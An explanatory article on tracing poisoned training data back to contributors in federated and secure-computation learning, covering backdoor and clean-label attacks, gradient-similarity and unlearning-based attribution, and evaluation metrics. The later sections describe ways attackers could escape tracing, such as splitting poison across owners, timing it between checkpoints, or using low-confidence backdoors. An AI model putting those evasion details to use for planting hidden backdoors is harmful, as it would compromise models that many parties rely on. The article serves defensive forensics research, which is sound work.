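# Attributing poisoned training data to individual contributors in collaborative and federated learning

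## Shared training, poisoned data and the auditor's question

In collaborative machine learning, several parties train one model together, and each supplies part of the data while keeping it hidden from the rest. Hospitals can build a diagnostic model this way without exchanging patient records, and banks can do the same with loan histories. However, any contributor can supply data that makes the finished model misbehave, which security researchers call poisoning, and the other parties cannot inspect that data. Tracing, or "poison forensics", starts when somebody notices a wrong output, suspects poisoning, and asks an auditor to work out which contributors caused it.

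As early as 2018, *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* described the difficulty as a paradox: the secrecy that makes parties willing to contribute also prevents anyone from tracing a bad prediction to the data behind it. In *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues similarly argue that cryptographic training improves privacy but sacrifices some robustness.

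### Loss, gradients and cosine similarity

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It gives each input a probability for every possible label. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on that label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

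The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves all the parameters a small step against the gradient, which lowers the loss on the current example, and repeats this for other examples many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

Two examples push a model the same way if their gradients, which are lists of numbers, point in the same direction. Cosine similarity measures this by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the lists' geometric lengths. The result ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 even though one is twice as long, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine similarity of 0. The same arithmetic applies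 to real gradients, which have millions of entries.

An auditor applies these tools to the loss on the wrong label that the model gave, rather than the loss on the correct label. Whatever lowered that loss during training helped produce the error.

### Two ways of training together

In federated learning, contributors (here called clients) keep their own data while a central server coordinates training. Existing uses include credit-risk prediction and next-word prediction (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*).

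1. The server sends the current parameters, w(t), to all clients or to a selection of them.
2. Client i trains the model for a while on its own data and arrives at slightly different parameters.
3. The client sends back the difference between its parameters and w(t). This difference is its update, g(i).
4. The server combines the updates and applies the result: w(t+1) = w(t) + α · Agg(g(1), …, g(n)), where α is a learning rate and Agg is the rule for combining.

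In the best-known version, federated averaging, Agg is the plain mean. Then the next round begins.

Averaging offers limited protection against a malicious client, because nothing in the basic protocol forces a client to send the update that honest training on its data would produce. Suppose ten clients update a single parameter. Nine honest clients each send +0.02, and a malicious one aims to raise the parameter by 0.50. If it sends 0.50, the average is only 0.068. If it multiplies its update by ten and sends 5.0, the average is 0.518, which achieves its aim in one round.

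In training by secure computation, the contributors, here called data owners, instead hand over their data in a form that no single server can read. A common technique is secret sharing. To share the number 7 among three servers, an owner might send them 62, 81 and 64. Each number looks random by itself, but they add up to 207, and the last two digits give the original number. The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, which is the main reason this kind of training is slow. By chaining such operations, the servers can run the whole training procedure, including computing gradients, without exposing a record to any of them. The system in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* achieves a similar result with special hardware, a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot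 inspect.

An auditor has different evidence to examine in federated learning and in secure computation. A federated server never has access to the data, but it can usually read each client's updates, unless it uses secure aggregation, which reveals only their sum. The servers in a secure computation hold everything but can't read any of it, so any tracing must also run inside the cryptography. However, the data owners in a secure computation can cheat only through their data, because the servers compute the gradients.

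### Kinds of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning as any adversarial attack on the training stage. It dates the first known case to 2006, in an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Poisoning attacks differ most in how much of the model's behaviour they are meant to change.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, called the trigger, to some training images and labels them all as a chosen target class, so the model learns to associate the mark with that class. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, in which a yellow sticker on a stop sign makes the model classify it as a speed limit sign. The model works normally without the sticker, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

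A single-target attack needs no trigger. It makes the model get one particular input wrong, such as one person's photograph, without affecting the rest. Subpopulation attacks are somewhat broader and target every input of a certain kind, such as loan applicants of a given age in a given region. They need more poisoned samples as the group gets larger, and NIST reports an impossibility result for defences against them. Jia and colleagues describe a related attack in federated learning, the "edge attack", which gives the attacker's label to examples from a distribution very unlike the ordinary data.

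Indiscriminate attacks are meant to make the model perform badly on all inputs. They are crude, and routine accuracy checks usually reveal them. In federated learning, the attacker also tends to need control of a large share of the clients. These attacks give an auditor no particular error to start from. Jia and colleagues exclude them to focus on stealthier attacks, as does most work on tracing.

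Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. In a wrong-label attack (often called "dirty-label" in the literature), the attacker also sets the labels and can label pictures of trucks as "bird". A clean-label attacker makes small changes to the inputs and leaves the labels correct, so even a person checking the data might notice nothing wrong. In practice, an attacker may have no control over the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing platform, but antivirus products decide its label. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, according to NIST, but they are based on more realistic assumptions about the attacker.

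A malicious federated client can either poison its local data and then follow the protocol, or craft its update directly, as the client with the tenfold update did. The choice affects detection. Crafted updates may look inconsistent from round to round because they aren't computed from a fixed dataset, whereas a client with poisoned data computes genuine updates from that data. NIST adds that federated models forget most backdoors if the malicious clients stop taking part regularly. This should help an auditor somewhat, since an attacker who has to keep taking part leaves more updates in the record.

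All of this assumes that the server is honest. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey that emphasizes accountability, points out that a malicious server can reweight updates, insert a backdoor, or send different models to different clients. Tracing among the clients can't identify the attacker in these cases, and the server could even use it to accuse someone else.

### The auditor's task

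The auditor starts with a misclassification event. Shan and colleagues introduced the term for this purpose and define it as an input the model got wrong, together with the wrong label it gave. The auditor may have only one such pair, and does not know the trigger, the type of attack, how much data the attacker poisoned or how many contributors took part.

The auditor can also use a record kept from training. In the federated method of Jia and colleagues, the server saves the global model and the clients' updates at certain rounds, called checkpoints. When the model gives a wrong answer, the server uses the checkpoints to calculate how far each client's updates pushed the model towards that answer, which is the client's responsibility score. Other methods estimate what the model would do without one contributor's data. Both approaches require someone to have planned for the audit before training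 began. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on poisoned code-completion models, notes that federated tracing typically requires stored gradient information, which code-completion models don't come with.

Auditors can't easily find the poisoners by retraining without each suspect in turn, because poisoning is a group effect. Shan and colleagues stress that an attack needs a critical mass of poisoned samples and that part of the set is unlikely to produce the same behaviour. A brute-force search therefore has to try combinations of samples, and their number grows exponentially. Searching over contributors instead of samples leaves fewer combinations, but still too many to test as the number of contributors grows. Ten owners form 1,023 possible groups of suspects, each of which would need its own training run, and a hundred clients form about 10^30.

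Before any of this, someone has to decide whether the event deserves an audit, which can be difficult. Models make many ordinary errors, and a wrong output can also come from an evasion attack, in which somebody alters the input after deployment without touching the training data. Shan and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both treat recognising a poisoning event as largely a separate problem, though both suggest that their tools can help with it. For the people under suspicion, the problems are connected, because an audit that starts from an innocent error has no guilty party to find.

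This affects whether the audit should output a ranking of all contributors by responsibility score or a list of the accused. A ranking always has somebody at the top, even when every contributor is honest, and it doesn't show how many names to take seriously. It is a reasonable guide to whom to investigate first, provided an investigation will follow. To produce a list, the auditor needs a rule that separates the scores of guilty contributors from those of innocent ones, either a threshold or, as in the method of Jia and colleagues, a clustering of the scores into groups. The list may be empty. People would act on it by expelling a client or dropping a data supplier, so mistakes in it do the most harm.

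### Why trace as well as defend

Most work on poisoning tries to stop it during training, by filtering suspicious updates or by combining updates in ways that limit the effect of outliers. Tracing is needed because these defences don't work reliably. Shan and colleagues explain that the planted behaviour is still dormant at the time of defence, so the defender has to look for something odd without knowing what. An attacker can also get in after the data have passed inspection, for example by breaching the server. After the attack, the auditor has an instance of the misbehaviour to work from and can ask a much narrower question.

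Uneven data also causes difficulty in federated learning. Honest clients with unusual data send unusual updates, which can make malicious updates hard to distinguish. Jia and colleagues found that training-time defences had limited effect when data were very uneven or malicious clients were numerous. They propose tracing as a second line of defence against attacks that get through, and NIST likewise describes forensics as an additional layer. An auditor also has more time, since an investigation can take hours or days while a filter has to keep pace with training.

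Tracing does not help the first victim, but Shan and colleagues put some weight on deterrence, because one successful audit is enough to expose an attacker. That seems right for a consortium of hospitals bound by contract. It is much less convincing for open federations of phones. One adversary can enrol many fake clients there, as *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* observes, and so loses little when the auditor exposes one of them.

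### Measuring how well tracing works

Researchers test a tracing method by poisoning a model themselves, so that they know the culprits, and comparing the method's output with the truth.

Two rates are the basic measures of a list of accused contributors. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of malicious contributors whom the method accuses. The false-positive rate is the share of honest contributors whom it accuses. If two of ten owners are malicious, and the auditor names one of them and one honest owner, the true-positive rate is 1/2 and the false-positive rate is 1/8. Some papers give the false-negative rate, which is 1 minus the true-positive rate, or the accuracy, which is the share of all contributors whom the method judged correctly. Accuracy can be misleading when few contributors are malicious. If five of a hundred clients are malicious, a method that accuses nobody is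 95% accurate.

Precision is the share of accused contributors who are guilty, and it depends on how many contributors are honest. If ten of 1,000 clients are malicious, and the audit has a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the auditor will accuse about five guilty clients and ten innocent ones, for a precision of one third. Shan and colleagues report precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8%, but for finding poisoned samples in a dataset that the auditor can read in full, rather than for identifying contributors whose data is hidden from the auditor.

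Rankings are scored with other measures, such as reciprocal rank and average precision. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the highest-placed malicious contributor. Average precision takes every malicious contributor into account. For each one, it takes the share of names from the top of the list down to that position who are malicious, then averages these shares. If two of ten owners are malicious and they rank first and third, the reciprocal rank is 1 and the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. With only one malicious contributor, the two measures are the same. Averaged over many events, they are called mean reciprocal rank (mRR) and mean average precision (mAP).

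Reciprocal rank and average precision are both above zero even when a method fails to identify the culprits. With one culprit among ten owners, a random ordering has an expected reciprocal rank of about 0.29. With four culprits among the ten, the worst possible ordering, which ranks all four last, has an average precision of 0.28.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious contributor scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, and random guessing gives 0.5. Like the ranking measures, it requires no threshold, so it can be high even when accusations fail. Suppose the two malicious owners score 0.41 and 0.38, no honest owner scores above 0.30, and the auditor has set the threshold at 0.45 to avoid accusing honest owners. Mean average precision, mean reciprocal rank and AUC are all 1, but the true-positive rate is 0 because neither malicious owner reaches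 the threshold.

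## Theory of gradient-similarity scores

When training starts, a model has no particular tendency to give the event's input its wrong label, so the loss on that label is usually high. The training steps account for the whole decrease to the low loss at the end, and gradient-similarity scores are based on the idea of dividing that decrease among the contributors whose data were used in those steps.

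### Dividing the loss among training steps

Write e for the event and L(w, e) for the loss on its wrong label when the model has parameters w. If training takes T steps, from w(0) to w(T), then

L(w(0), e) − L(w(T), e) = Σ over t of [L(w(t), e) − L(w(t+1), e)].

This is exact because every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If each step uses a single training example, an example's responsibility is the sum of the brackets for the steps that used it. Garima, Liu and colleagues proposed this measure, called TracIn, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). They wanted to explain predictions and find mislabelled data, and did not consider attackers.

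The exact version is impractical for two reasons. It requires knowing the event during training, so that its loss can be measured before and after every step. Real training also computes each step from a batch of examples, and there is no obvious way to divide the resulting change in loss among them.

An approximation helps with both. Over a small step the loss changes almost along a straight line, so

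L(w(t+1), e) ≈ L(w(t), e) + ⟨∇L(w(t), e), w(t+1) − w(t)⟩.

Here ∇L is the gradient, and ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product of two lists, which is the cosine similarity before the division by their lengths. Plain gradient descent on a training example z moves the parameters by −α∇L(w(t), z), where α is the learning rate. Substituting this gives

fall in the loss on e ≈ α ⟨∇L(w(t), e), ∇L(w(t), z)⟩.

If the two gradients are (3, 4) and (6, 8) and the step size α is 0.001, the inner product is 50 and the loss on the wrong label falls by about 0.05. A negative inner product means the training step on that example raised the loss on the wrong label, which made the error less likely. The approximation leaves out terms of order α², which are small when the steps are small.

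A training step on a batch of b examples follows the mean of their gradients. The inner product with a mean is the mean of the inner products, so each example's score is α/b times its own inner product.

Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a small, 240,000-parameter network for handwritten digits. Across 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. They chose low learning rates, which make the approximation more accurate.

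The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most training uses momentum, in which each step includes part of the earlier steps. At the usual momentum setting of 0.9, about nine tenths of an example's total contribution to the model's updates comes in later steps, when the model is processing other people's examples. Garima and colleagues expected the practical formula to keep its form under other optimisers but did not derive it for those cases.

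In federated learning, Jia and colleagues apply the same expansion to rounds instead of steps. Client i's score is

s(i) = −Σ α(t) ⟨∇L(w(t), e), g(i, t)⟩,

summed over the saved rounds in which the client took part, where g(i, t) is its update in round t. (They add a second score, from a different input, to deal with uneven data.) The minus sign is there because an update, like any training step, goes against the gradient. The formula treats each update as if the server had applied it alone. Under plain averaging with the same number of clients in every round, this multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves the ranking intact. Under a rule such as the median, the server may have discarded an update that still counts towards the client's score. A round also moves the parameters further than a single step does, which puts more strain on the straight-line approximation. Jia and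 colleagues assume that it holds near each saved model and acknowledge that it may fail in practice.

### What checkpoints change

Replaying every training step for each audit would cost too much, so Garima and colleagues also give a version that uses only saved checkpoints c:

TracInCP(z, e) = Σ over c of α(c) ⟨∇L(w(c), z), ∇L(w(c), e)⟩.

It assumes that training uses each example exactly once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate, and it evaluates the gradients at the next checkpoint instead of when the example is used.

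This changes the meaning of the score. Every example now receives a score at every checkpoint, even if it wasn't used in training around that time. Garima and colleagues note that the score can be computed even for an example that was never in the training set. Because the score measures how much an example would have changed the loss at those checkpoints, it is a slightly odd basis for accusing someone of having changed it.

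The checkpoint version does, however, give identical examples identical scores. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) observe that step-by-step scores can differ greatly between two identical examples only because one fell into an earlier batch. In one of their experiments, the median loss on the planted examples varied by seven orders of magnitude within a single pass through the data. The checkpoint version also identified the planted examples better, despite its weaker theoretical basis.

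### From inner products to cosine similarity

A more serious defect of inner products for tracing is that they give low scores to examples the model has learned well. An example's gradient is the product of the loss's derivative with respect to the model's output and the output's derivative with respect to the parameters. The first factor shrinks as the model learns the example. In a two-class model with cross-entropy loss, it is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the example's label. This is 0.4 at p = 0.6 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the second example's gradient is about 400 times shorter if the other factor is the same. Poisoned examples resemble one another and train the model toward the same behavior, so models tend to learn them quickly and confidently. Their gradients are then very short for most of training, so the attack's success causes an inner-product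 score to rank them as unimportant.

Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty and demonstrate it with an experiment designed to be unrealistically easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while those trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes, so the added images were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four existing methods they tested, including TracIn and TracInCP, consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential training images for a new zero, and one method ranked frogs highest.

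Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, which turns the inner product into cosine similarity:

GAS(z, e) = Σ over c of α(c) cos(∇L(w(c), z), ∇L(w(c), e)).

GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. With rescaled gradients, the five top-ranked images were consistently zeros. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when all the planted images rank above all the clean ones, rose by a factor of up to 25.

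Dividing by the length of the event's own gradient also matters, because a few checkpoints could otherwise dominate the sum. That gradient is longest early in training and whenever the model still assigns a higher probability to a different label.

Cosine similarity discards real information, because longer gradients move a model further. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept this but argue that the older scores depend almost exclusively on length. Using cosine similarity also means that GAS scores no longer add up to the fall in loss, so an auditor can use them to rank suspects but can't read a score as a share of the blame.

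With the attacked input known, GAS or a variant that rescales each network layer separately found the poisoned examples almost perfectly in two of four published attacks, a speech-recognition backdoor and a text attack with 50 poisoned examples and 67,349 clean ones. They found most of the poisoned examples in the other two, which were image attacks. In these tests, the investigators could read all the training data and were looking for poisoned examples rather than the contributors who supplied them.

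### From examples to owners

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, adapted GAS to identify data owners in training by secure computation. Let D(i) be owner i's dataset, with n(i) examples. They considered these scores:

- Example average: (1/n(i)) × the sum of GAS(z, e) over all z in D(i).
- Pooled gradient: Σ over c of α(c) cos(∇L(w(c), D(i)), ∇L(w(c), e)), where ∇L(w(c), D(i)) is the sum of the gradients of all the owner's examples.
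- Top-k average: (1/k) × the sum of the k largest values of GAS(z, e) in D(i).

Unlike the example average, the pooled gradient brings back the low-loss penalty within each owner's dataset, because it adds up the gradients before rescaling them. Suppose the event's gradient is (1, 0), and an owner has one poisoned example with gradient (0.1, 0), which the model has nearly learned, and one clean example with gradient (0, 1). The example average is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The pooled gradient is (0.1, 1), and its cosine similarity with the event's gradient is about 0.10.

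Both scores also dilute the effect of a few poisoned examples when an owner has many clean ones. In an invented case that leaves out the learning-rate weights, an owner has 5,000 examples, of which 5 are poisoned and have a similarity of 0.9 with the event. The clean ones average 0, and the few dozen most similar of them are near 0.2. The owner's example average is 5 × 0.9/5,000 = 0.0009, compared with an expected 0 for an honest owner. If clean similarities have a standard deviation of about 0.07, the averages of two honest owners will commonly differ by more than that by chance.

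The top-32 average is (5 × 0.9 + 27 × 0.2)/32 = 0.31, against 0.20 for an honest owner, so the five poisoned examples now clearly raise the score. Rose and colleagues adopted this score.

The right k depends on the attack, which the auditor doesn't know. With k = 1, a single outlier determines an owner's score, and with k equal to the size of the dataset, the score is the plain average again. Rose and colleagues chose k = 32 for images. For a standard backdoor with four malicious owners, raising k from 32 to 64 cut the true-positive rate from nearly 1 to below 0.4, while a subpopulation attack was easiest to trace at k = 256. The backdoor attack used 2,500 poisoned images, or about 625 per malicious owner, more than enough to fill the top 64 places, so dilution by clean images alone cannot explain the drop. Many of the poisoned images must have aligned with the event no better than ordinary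 images did.

Top-k scores can also disadvantage honest owners with large datasets, because the highest similarities in a larger dataset tend to be higher. If the clean similarities in the example follow a bell curve, an honest owner with 50,000 examples would have a top-32 average of about 0.25 instead of 0.20. The experiments in *UTrace* divided the data almost evenly among owners, so they don't test this effect.

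An attacker might try to hide by giving the same poison to several owners. Methods that remove one dataset and measure what changes can miss this poison because, as Garima and colleagues point out, deleting one of two copies probably has no effect, even if the copies together matter a great deal. Gradient similarity avoids this problem at fixed model parameters. An example's score then depends only on its own gradient and the event's gradient, so four owners with the same poison all get the same high score.

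The condition "at fixed model parameters" matters because extra copies change training. The model learns the attack sooner, and the poison's gradients become shorter and may change direction. Cosine similarity corrects only for the length. Splitting a fixed amount of poison among owners has a different effect from copying it. If the five poisoned examples in the invented case went to five owners, one each, each owner's top-32 average would be (0.9 + 31 × 0.2)/32 = 0.22, which is hard to tell from an honest owner's 0.20.

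### A compact training record

These scores need the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint. In its image experiments, *UTrace* used 50,000 examples, 50 checkpoints and a network with about 11 million parameters. Full gradients would take up roughly 110 terabytes at four bytes per number. *UTrace* instead stores 64 numbers per example and checkpoint, which comes to about 640 megabytes before encryption. The auditor can trace an event using these numbers instead of the data, so owners can delete their datasets after training. The encrypted version performs the same arithmetic on secret shares.

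Part of the saving comes from keeping only the gradients of the network's last layer, or its last two for text and malware. The last layer receives a list of features, which are the network's internal description of the input, and turns them into a score for each label. Its gradient consists of all the products of a feature and an output error, where the output error says how far each label's score should move. Garima and colleagues show that the inner product of two such gradients therefore splits in two:

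⟨gradient of z, gradient of e⟩ = ⟨output error of z, output error of e⟩ × ⟨features of z, features of e⟩.

Suppose the event is a truck with a trigger that the model classified as a bird. A poisoned truck with the same trigger and the label "bird" matches it on both factors, output error and features. An ordinary bird matches on the output error but has different features. An ordinary truck with its correct label may have similar features, but its output error points the other way, which makes the product negative. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning in a filter for image-and-text data. Examples with similar features reinforce one another when they also push the outputs towards the same target.

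Hammoudeh and Lowd's results give some support for this shortcut. In one of their image networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the event's gradient. However, which of the two layers dominated depended on the attack, so recording only the last layer could miss much of the signal.

Researchers disagree about which layer to use for language models. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argued that scores from late layers overestimate influence because the gradients of different examples largely cancel out there, and recommended the first layer, which represents individual words. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found that cancellation is an unreliable guide. In their tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, the middle layers worked best. They tested for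 randomly corrupted training data, so the result may not apply to deliberate poisoning, but it makes the last layer a doubtful default for text.

The rest of the saving comes from random projection, which replaces a long list of numbers with a few random mixtures of its entries. To see why this preserves inner products on average, take two lists, (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂). Toss a coin for each position to choose a sign, s₁ and s₂, and reduce the lists to s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ and s₁v₁ + s₂v₂. The product of these two numbers is

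u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + s₁s₂(u₁v₂ + u₂v₁).

The last term is positive as often as it is negative and averages to zero, which leaves the inner product of the original lists. *UTrace* uses random numbers from a bell curve instead of signs, and 64 mixtures instead of one. It multiplies the gradient by a random matrix R with 64 rows, whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/64. The average of RᵀR is then the identity matrix, so the average of ⟨Ru, Rv⟩ is ⟨u, v⟩.

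A single projection can still be inaccurate. For two perpendicular lists of length 1, the error has a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125, which is larger than the spread of 0.07 in the dilution example. Rose and colleagues draw a fresh matrix at each checkpoint, so that one unlucky matrix can't distort the entire score. Averaging independent errors over 50 equally weighted checkpoints would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.018. The guarantee applies only to inner products. Cosine similarity also needs the lengths, which *UTrace* computes from the shortened lists, so its cosines are only approximately right on average.

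### Attacks learned between checkpoints

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues recommend saving more checkpoints where the loss is falling fastest, and few at the unstable start or after training has converged. In their digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did. But an auditor preparing for an unknown attack can watch only the overall training loss, while the relevant fall is in the loss on an event that nobody has yet seen.

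*UTrace* therefore spaces its checkpoints evenly. Its image models trained for about 23,400 steps, so 50 evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 470 steps apart. If the model learns a backdoor between two checkpoints, neither captures the steps in which it was learned. By the next checkpoint, the poison's gradients are small and barely affect an inner-product score. Cosine similarity can still detect their direction, but that direction may differ from the one they had while the model was learning the attack.

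Attacks that the model learns late are especially hard to trace with these scores, because the formula weights each checkpoint by its learning rate. The image models in *UTrace* cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 10, 20 and 25 of 30, an epoch being one pass through the data. If checkpoints were spread evenly, the first ten epochs would carry about nine tenths of the total weight, and a checkpoint from the last five would count a thousandth as much as one from the first ten. An auditor could weight all checkpoints equally. Garima and colleagues found that this made little difference when they searched for mislabelled images, but it might still matter for an attack learned late.

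### Must poison align with the event?

Rose and colleagues assume that honest data do not align with the event closely enough to produce it, so poisoned data must align more closely. The loss expansion gives good reason to believe something like this. If the loss on the wrong label fell from 4.6 to 0.1, the steps that lowered it must together have had positive inner products with the event. When only a few examples are poisoned, each has to contribute a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd also argue that poison must align with its target at some point in training. Li and colleagues argue that a small poisoned set needs a strong collective influence to succeed.

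However, the argument covers all parameters and all training steps, while the stored record covers only one or two layers at a few dozen points in training. A high score also doesn't show that data are poisoned, since even an ordinary mistake has some training data that align with it best. The expansion doesn't prove that honest data score lower than poison, so this needs to be tested in each application.

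A more basic problem is that the expansion credits each step to the data used in that step, even if earlier data made the step effective. Suppose the event's loss falls by one for each unit of u × v, where u is how strongly a feature in the network responds to the event's input, and v is how strongly the last layer counts that feature towards the wrong label. Both start at 0. Poisoned data raise u to 1, but u × v is still 0, so the poison gets no responsibility. Then an honest owner's ordinary pictures of the target class, which also activate the feature, raise v to 1. The loss falls by one, and the honest owner gets all the responsibility, although the same step would have done nothing without the poison. If the steps had come in the opposite order, the poison would have got all the responsibility.

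Scoring all the data again at a later checkpoint would partly correct this, because the poison's push on u lowers the loss once v is above zero. But u belongs to the earlier layers, which a last-layer record leaves out. Rose and colleagues say that the assumption held for all ten attacks they tried, though their scores separated guilty from honest owners much less well in two clean-label attacks on images. They say poison might act indirectly through the network's features, but leave open whether anyone can build such an attack.

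## Theory of unlearning scores

Unlearning scores are based on the counterfactual question of whether the model would have made the error without a given owner's data. In the u × v example, this criterion attributes the error better than the gradient score did. Without the poisoner's data, u stays at 0 and the error never appears, but the error still appears without the honest owner's data, as long as another owner also supplied ordinary pictures of the target class.

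### Full retraining and approximate unlearning

The direct way to answer the question is to train a new model from scratch on everyone else's data. If w(−i) are the new parameters, owner i's responsibility score is

L(w(−i), e) − L(w, e),

the rise in the loss on the wrong label when the owner's data are absent. This takes one full training run per owner. Training also involves chance, such as the random starting parameters, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different losses. An auditor could mistake that difference for an owner's influence.

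Approximate unlearning makes a short adjustment to the finished model instead. Shan and colleagues give the suspect examples a new label that stands for "no knowledge" and assigns equal probability to every class. They then continue training, with this label on the suspect examples and the original labels on everything else. If D′ is the suspect set, the adjusted model minimises

Σ over D′ of loss(output, uniform label) + Σ over the other data of loss(output, original label).

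A model that is uncertain about some examples is different from one that never saw them. A model retrained without an honest owner's photograph of a truck would probably still recognise it, because other owners supplied trucks too. Approximate unlearning instead trains the model to be unsure about the photograph. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about checking whether unlearning has worked. After unlearning a random set of clean examples, a model should do about as well on them as before, so poor accuracy on them does not show that unlearning worked.

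Influence functions, an older shortcut, use second derivatives of the loss to estimate how the model would change if a single example were missing. When Shan and colleagues tried them on a simple backdoor, precision and recall both stayed below 69%. On a dataset of 1.3 million images, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They attribute the poor accuracy to the group effect of poisoning, so they test groups of examples instead.

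### Poison Forensics: unlearning clusters

Poison Forensics, a method by Shan and colleagues, looks for poisoned examples in a dataset that the auditor can read. It discards clean examples until only the poisoned ones are left.

1. For every training example, the auditor computes the gradient of the loss on the "no knowledge" label, using only the model's last layer. In large models, a random 1% of that layer's parameters is enough.
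2. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, splits the examples into two groups with similar gradients.
3. The auditor unlearns one group from the original model and measures the event's loss again. If the loss has not risen, the group is innocent and the auditor discards it. The other group gets the same test.
4. The auditor splits the remaining examples again and repeats the test, until no group can be split or discarded. Whatever remains is the suspected poison.

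The last-layer formula explains why the gradients in step 1 separate poisoned from clean data. In this formula, a gradient is the product of features and output errors. With the uniform label, an ordinary bird image and a truck image containing the trigger that the model classifies as a bird have nearly the same output error, but their features differ, so their gradients do too.

For a backdoor in a ten-class image model, the event's loss started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when Shan and colleagues unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 when they unlearned a poisoned one. For a clean-label attack on a single image, the loss started at 0.61, fell to 0.39 with an innocent cluster unlearned and rose to 8.81 with a poisoned one unlearned. Tracing the clean-label attack took 10.7 rounds of clustering on average, compared with 3.2 for the backdoor, because its poison lies closer to the honest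 data.

Shan and colleagues also offer a proof that the test in step 3 points the right way. Let α be the clean share of the training data before the removal and α′ the clean share afterwards. Let P and P′ be the model's expected loss on poisoned data before and after. If training finds the model with the lowest possible expected loss both times, then

(α − α′)(P − P′) ≥ 0.

So if the loss on poisoned data falls, the clean share of the remaining data cannot have grown. The theorem as stated also covers a loss that stays the same, but when P = P′ the left side is 0 whatever happened to the clean share, so we can't conclude anything from the inequality. This gap matters when several owners hold the same poison.

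### Camel: unlearning owners

Camel, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built for training by secure computation, unlearns each owner's dataset as a whole. As Rose and colleagues describe it, the servers create and store one adjusted model per owner, each time starting from the trained model and approximately unlearning that owner's dataset. When an event arrives, they run it through each adjusted model. An owner is a suspect if removing their dataset corrects the error or sharply raises the loss on the wrong label.

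Nearly all the computation happens before the event, so each audit needs only one prediction per owner. The output identifies owners but reveals nothing about individual examples.

However, Camel loses an advantage of clustering. Poison Forensics can gather similar poison from five suppliers into one cluster and unlearn it all at once, because its clusters ignore who supplied what. Camel groups data by owner, so each test would unlearn one owner's share and leave four fifths of that poison in place. Clustering under encryption might fix this, but Rose and colleagues think it would take too much computation, because the system would have to process the entire dataset in every round to avoid leaking which examples it had discarded.

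### How much the score rises

Rose and colleagues work out what approximate unlearning should do to a backdoor, using an idealised learner instead of a neural network. For any input, this learner outputs the frequency of each label among the training examples with that input. If only poisoned examples carry the trigger, and a share p of them have the attacker's target label, the learner gives that label probability p on any triggered input.

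Now unlearn an owner who holds a share r of the poison. That share changes from its old labels to the uniform label, which puts 1/C on each of the C classes. The new probability is (1 − r)p + r/C, or

new probability = p + r(1/C − p).

Unlearning an honest owner changes nothing, because that owner has no triggered examples. With ten classes and four malicious owners who hold equal shares of the triggered examples, r = 1/4. If p = 0.999, unlearning one malicious owner lowers the probability to 0.774 and raises the loss from 0.001 to 0.256. If p = 0.12, the probability falls to 0.115 and the loss rises only from 2.12 to 2.16.

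| Share of the poison unlearned | Loss when p = 0.999 | Loss when p = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.001 | 2.12 |
| 1/10 | 0.095 | 2.14 |
| 1/4 | 0.256 | 2.16 |
| 1/2 | 0.60 | 2.21 |
| all | 2.30 | 2.30 |

An attack with p = 0.12 still works, because the other nine classes average 0.098 and the target label remains the most probable. In this idealised setting, an attacker could reach p = 0.12 by labelling about 2% of the triggered pictures "bird" and giving the rest random labels. Unlearning even a lone attacker would then raise the loss by only 0.18. Rose and colleagues built an attack on this principle.

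The left-hand column of losses shows why confident backdoors are fairly easy to trace. When the loss starts near zero, a modest drop in probability makes it hundreds of times larger. The score still shrinks as more owners share the poisoned data, so a threshold that detects a lone poisoner could miss a group of ten.

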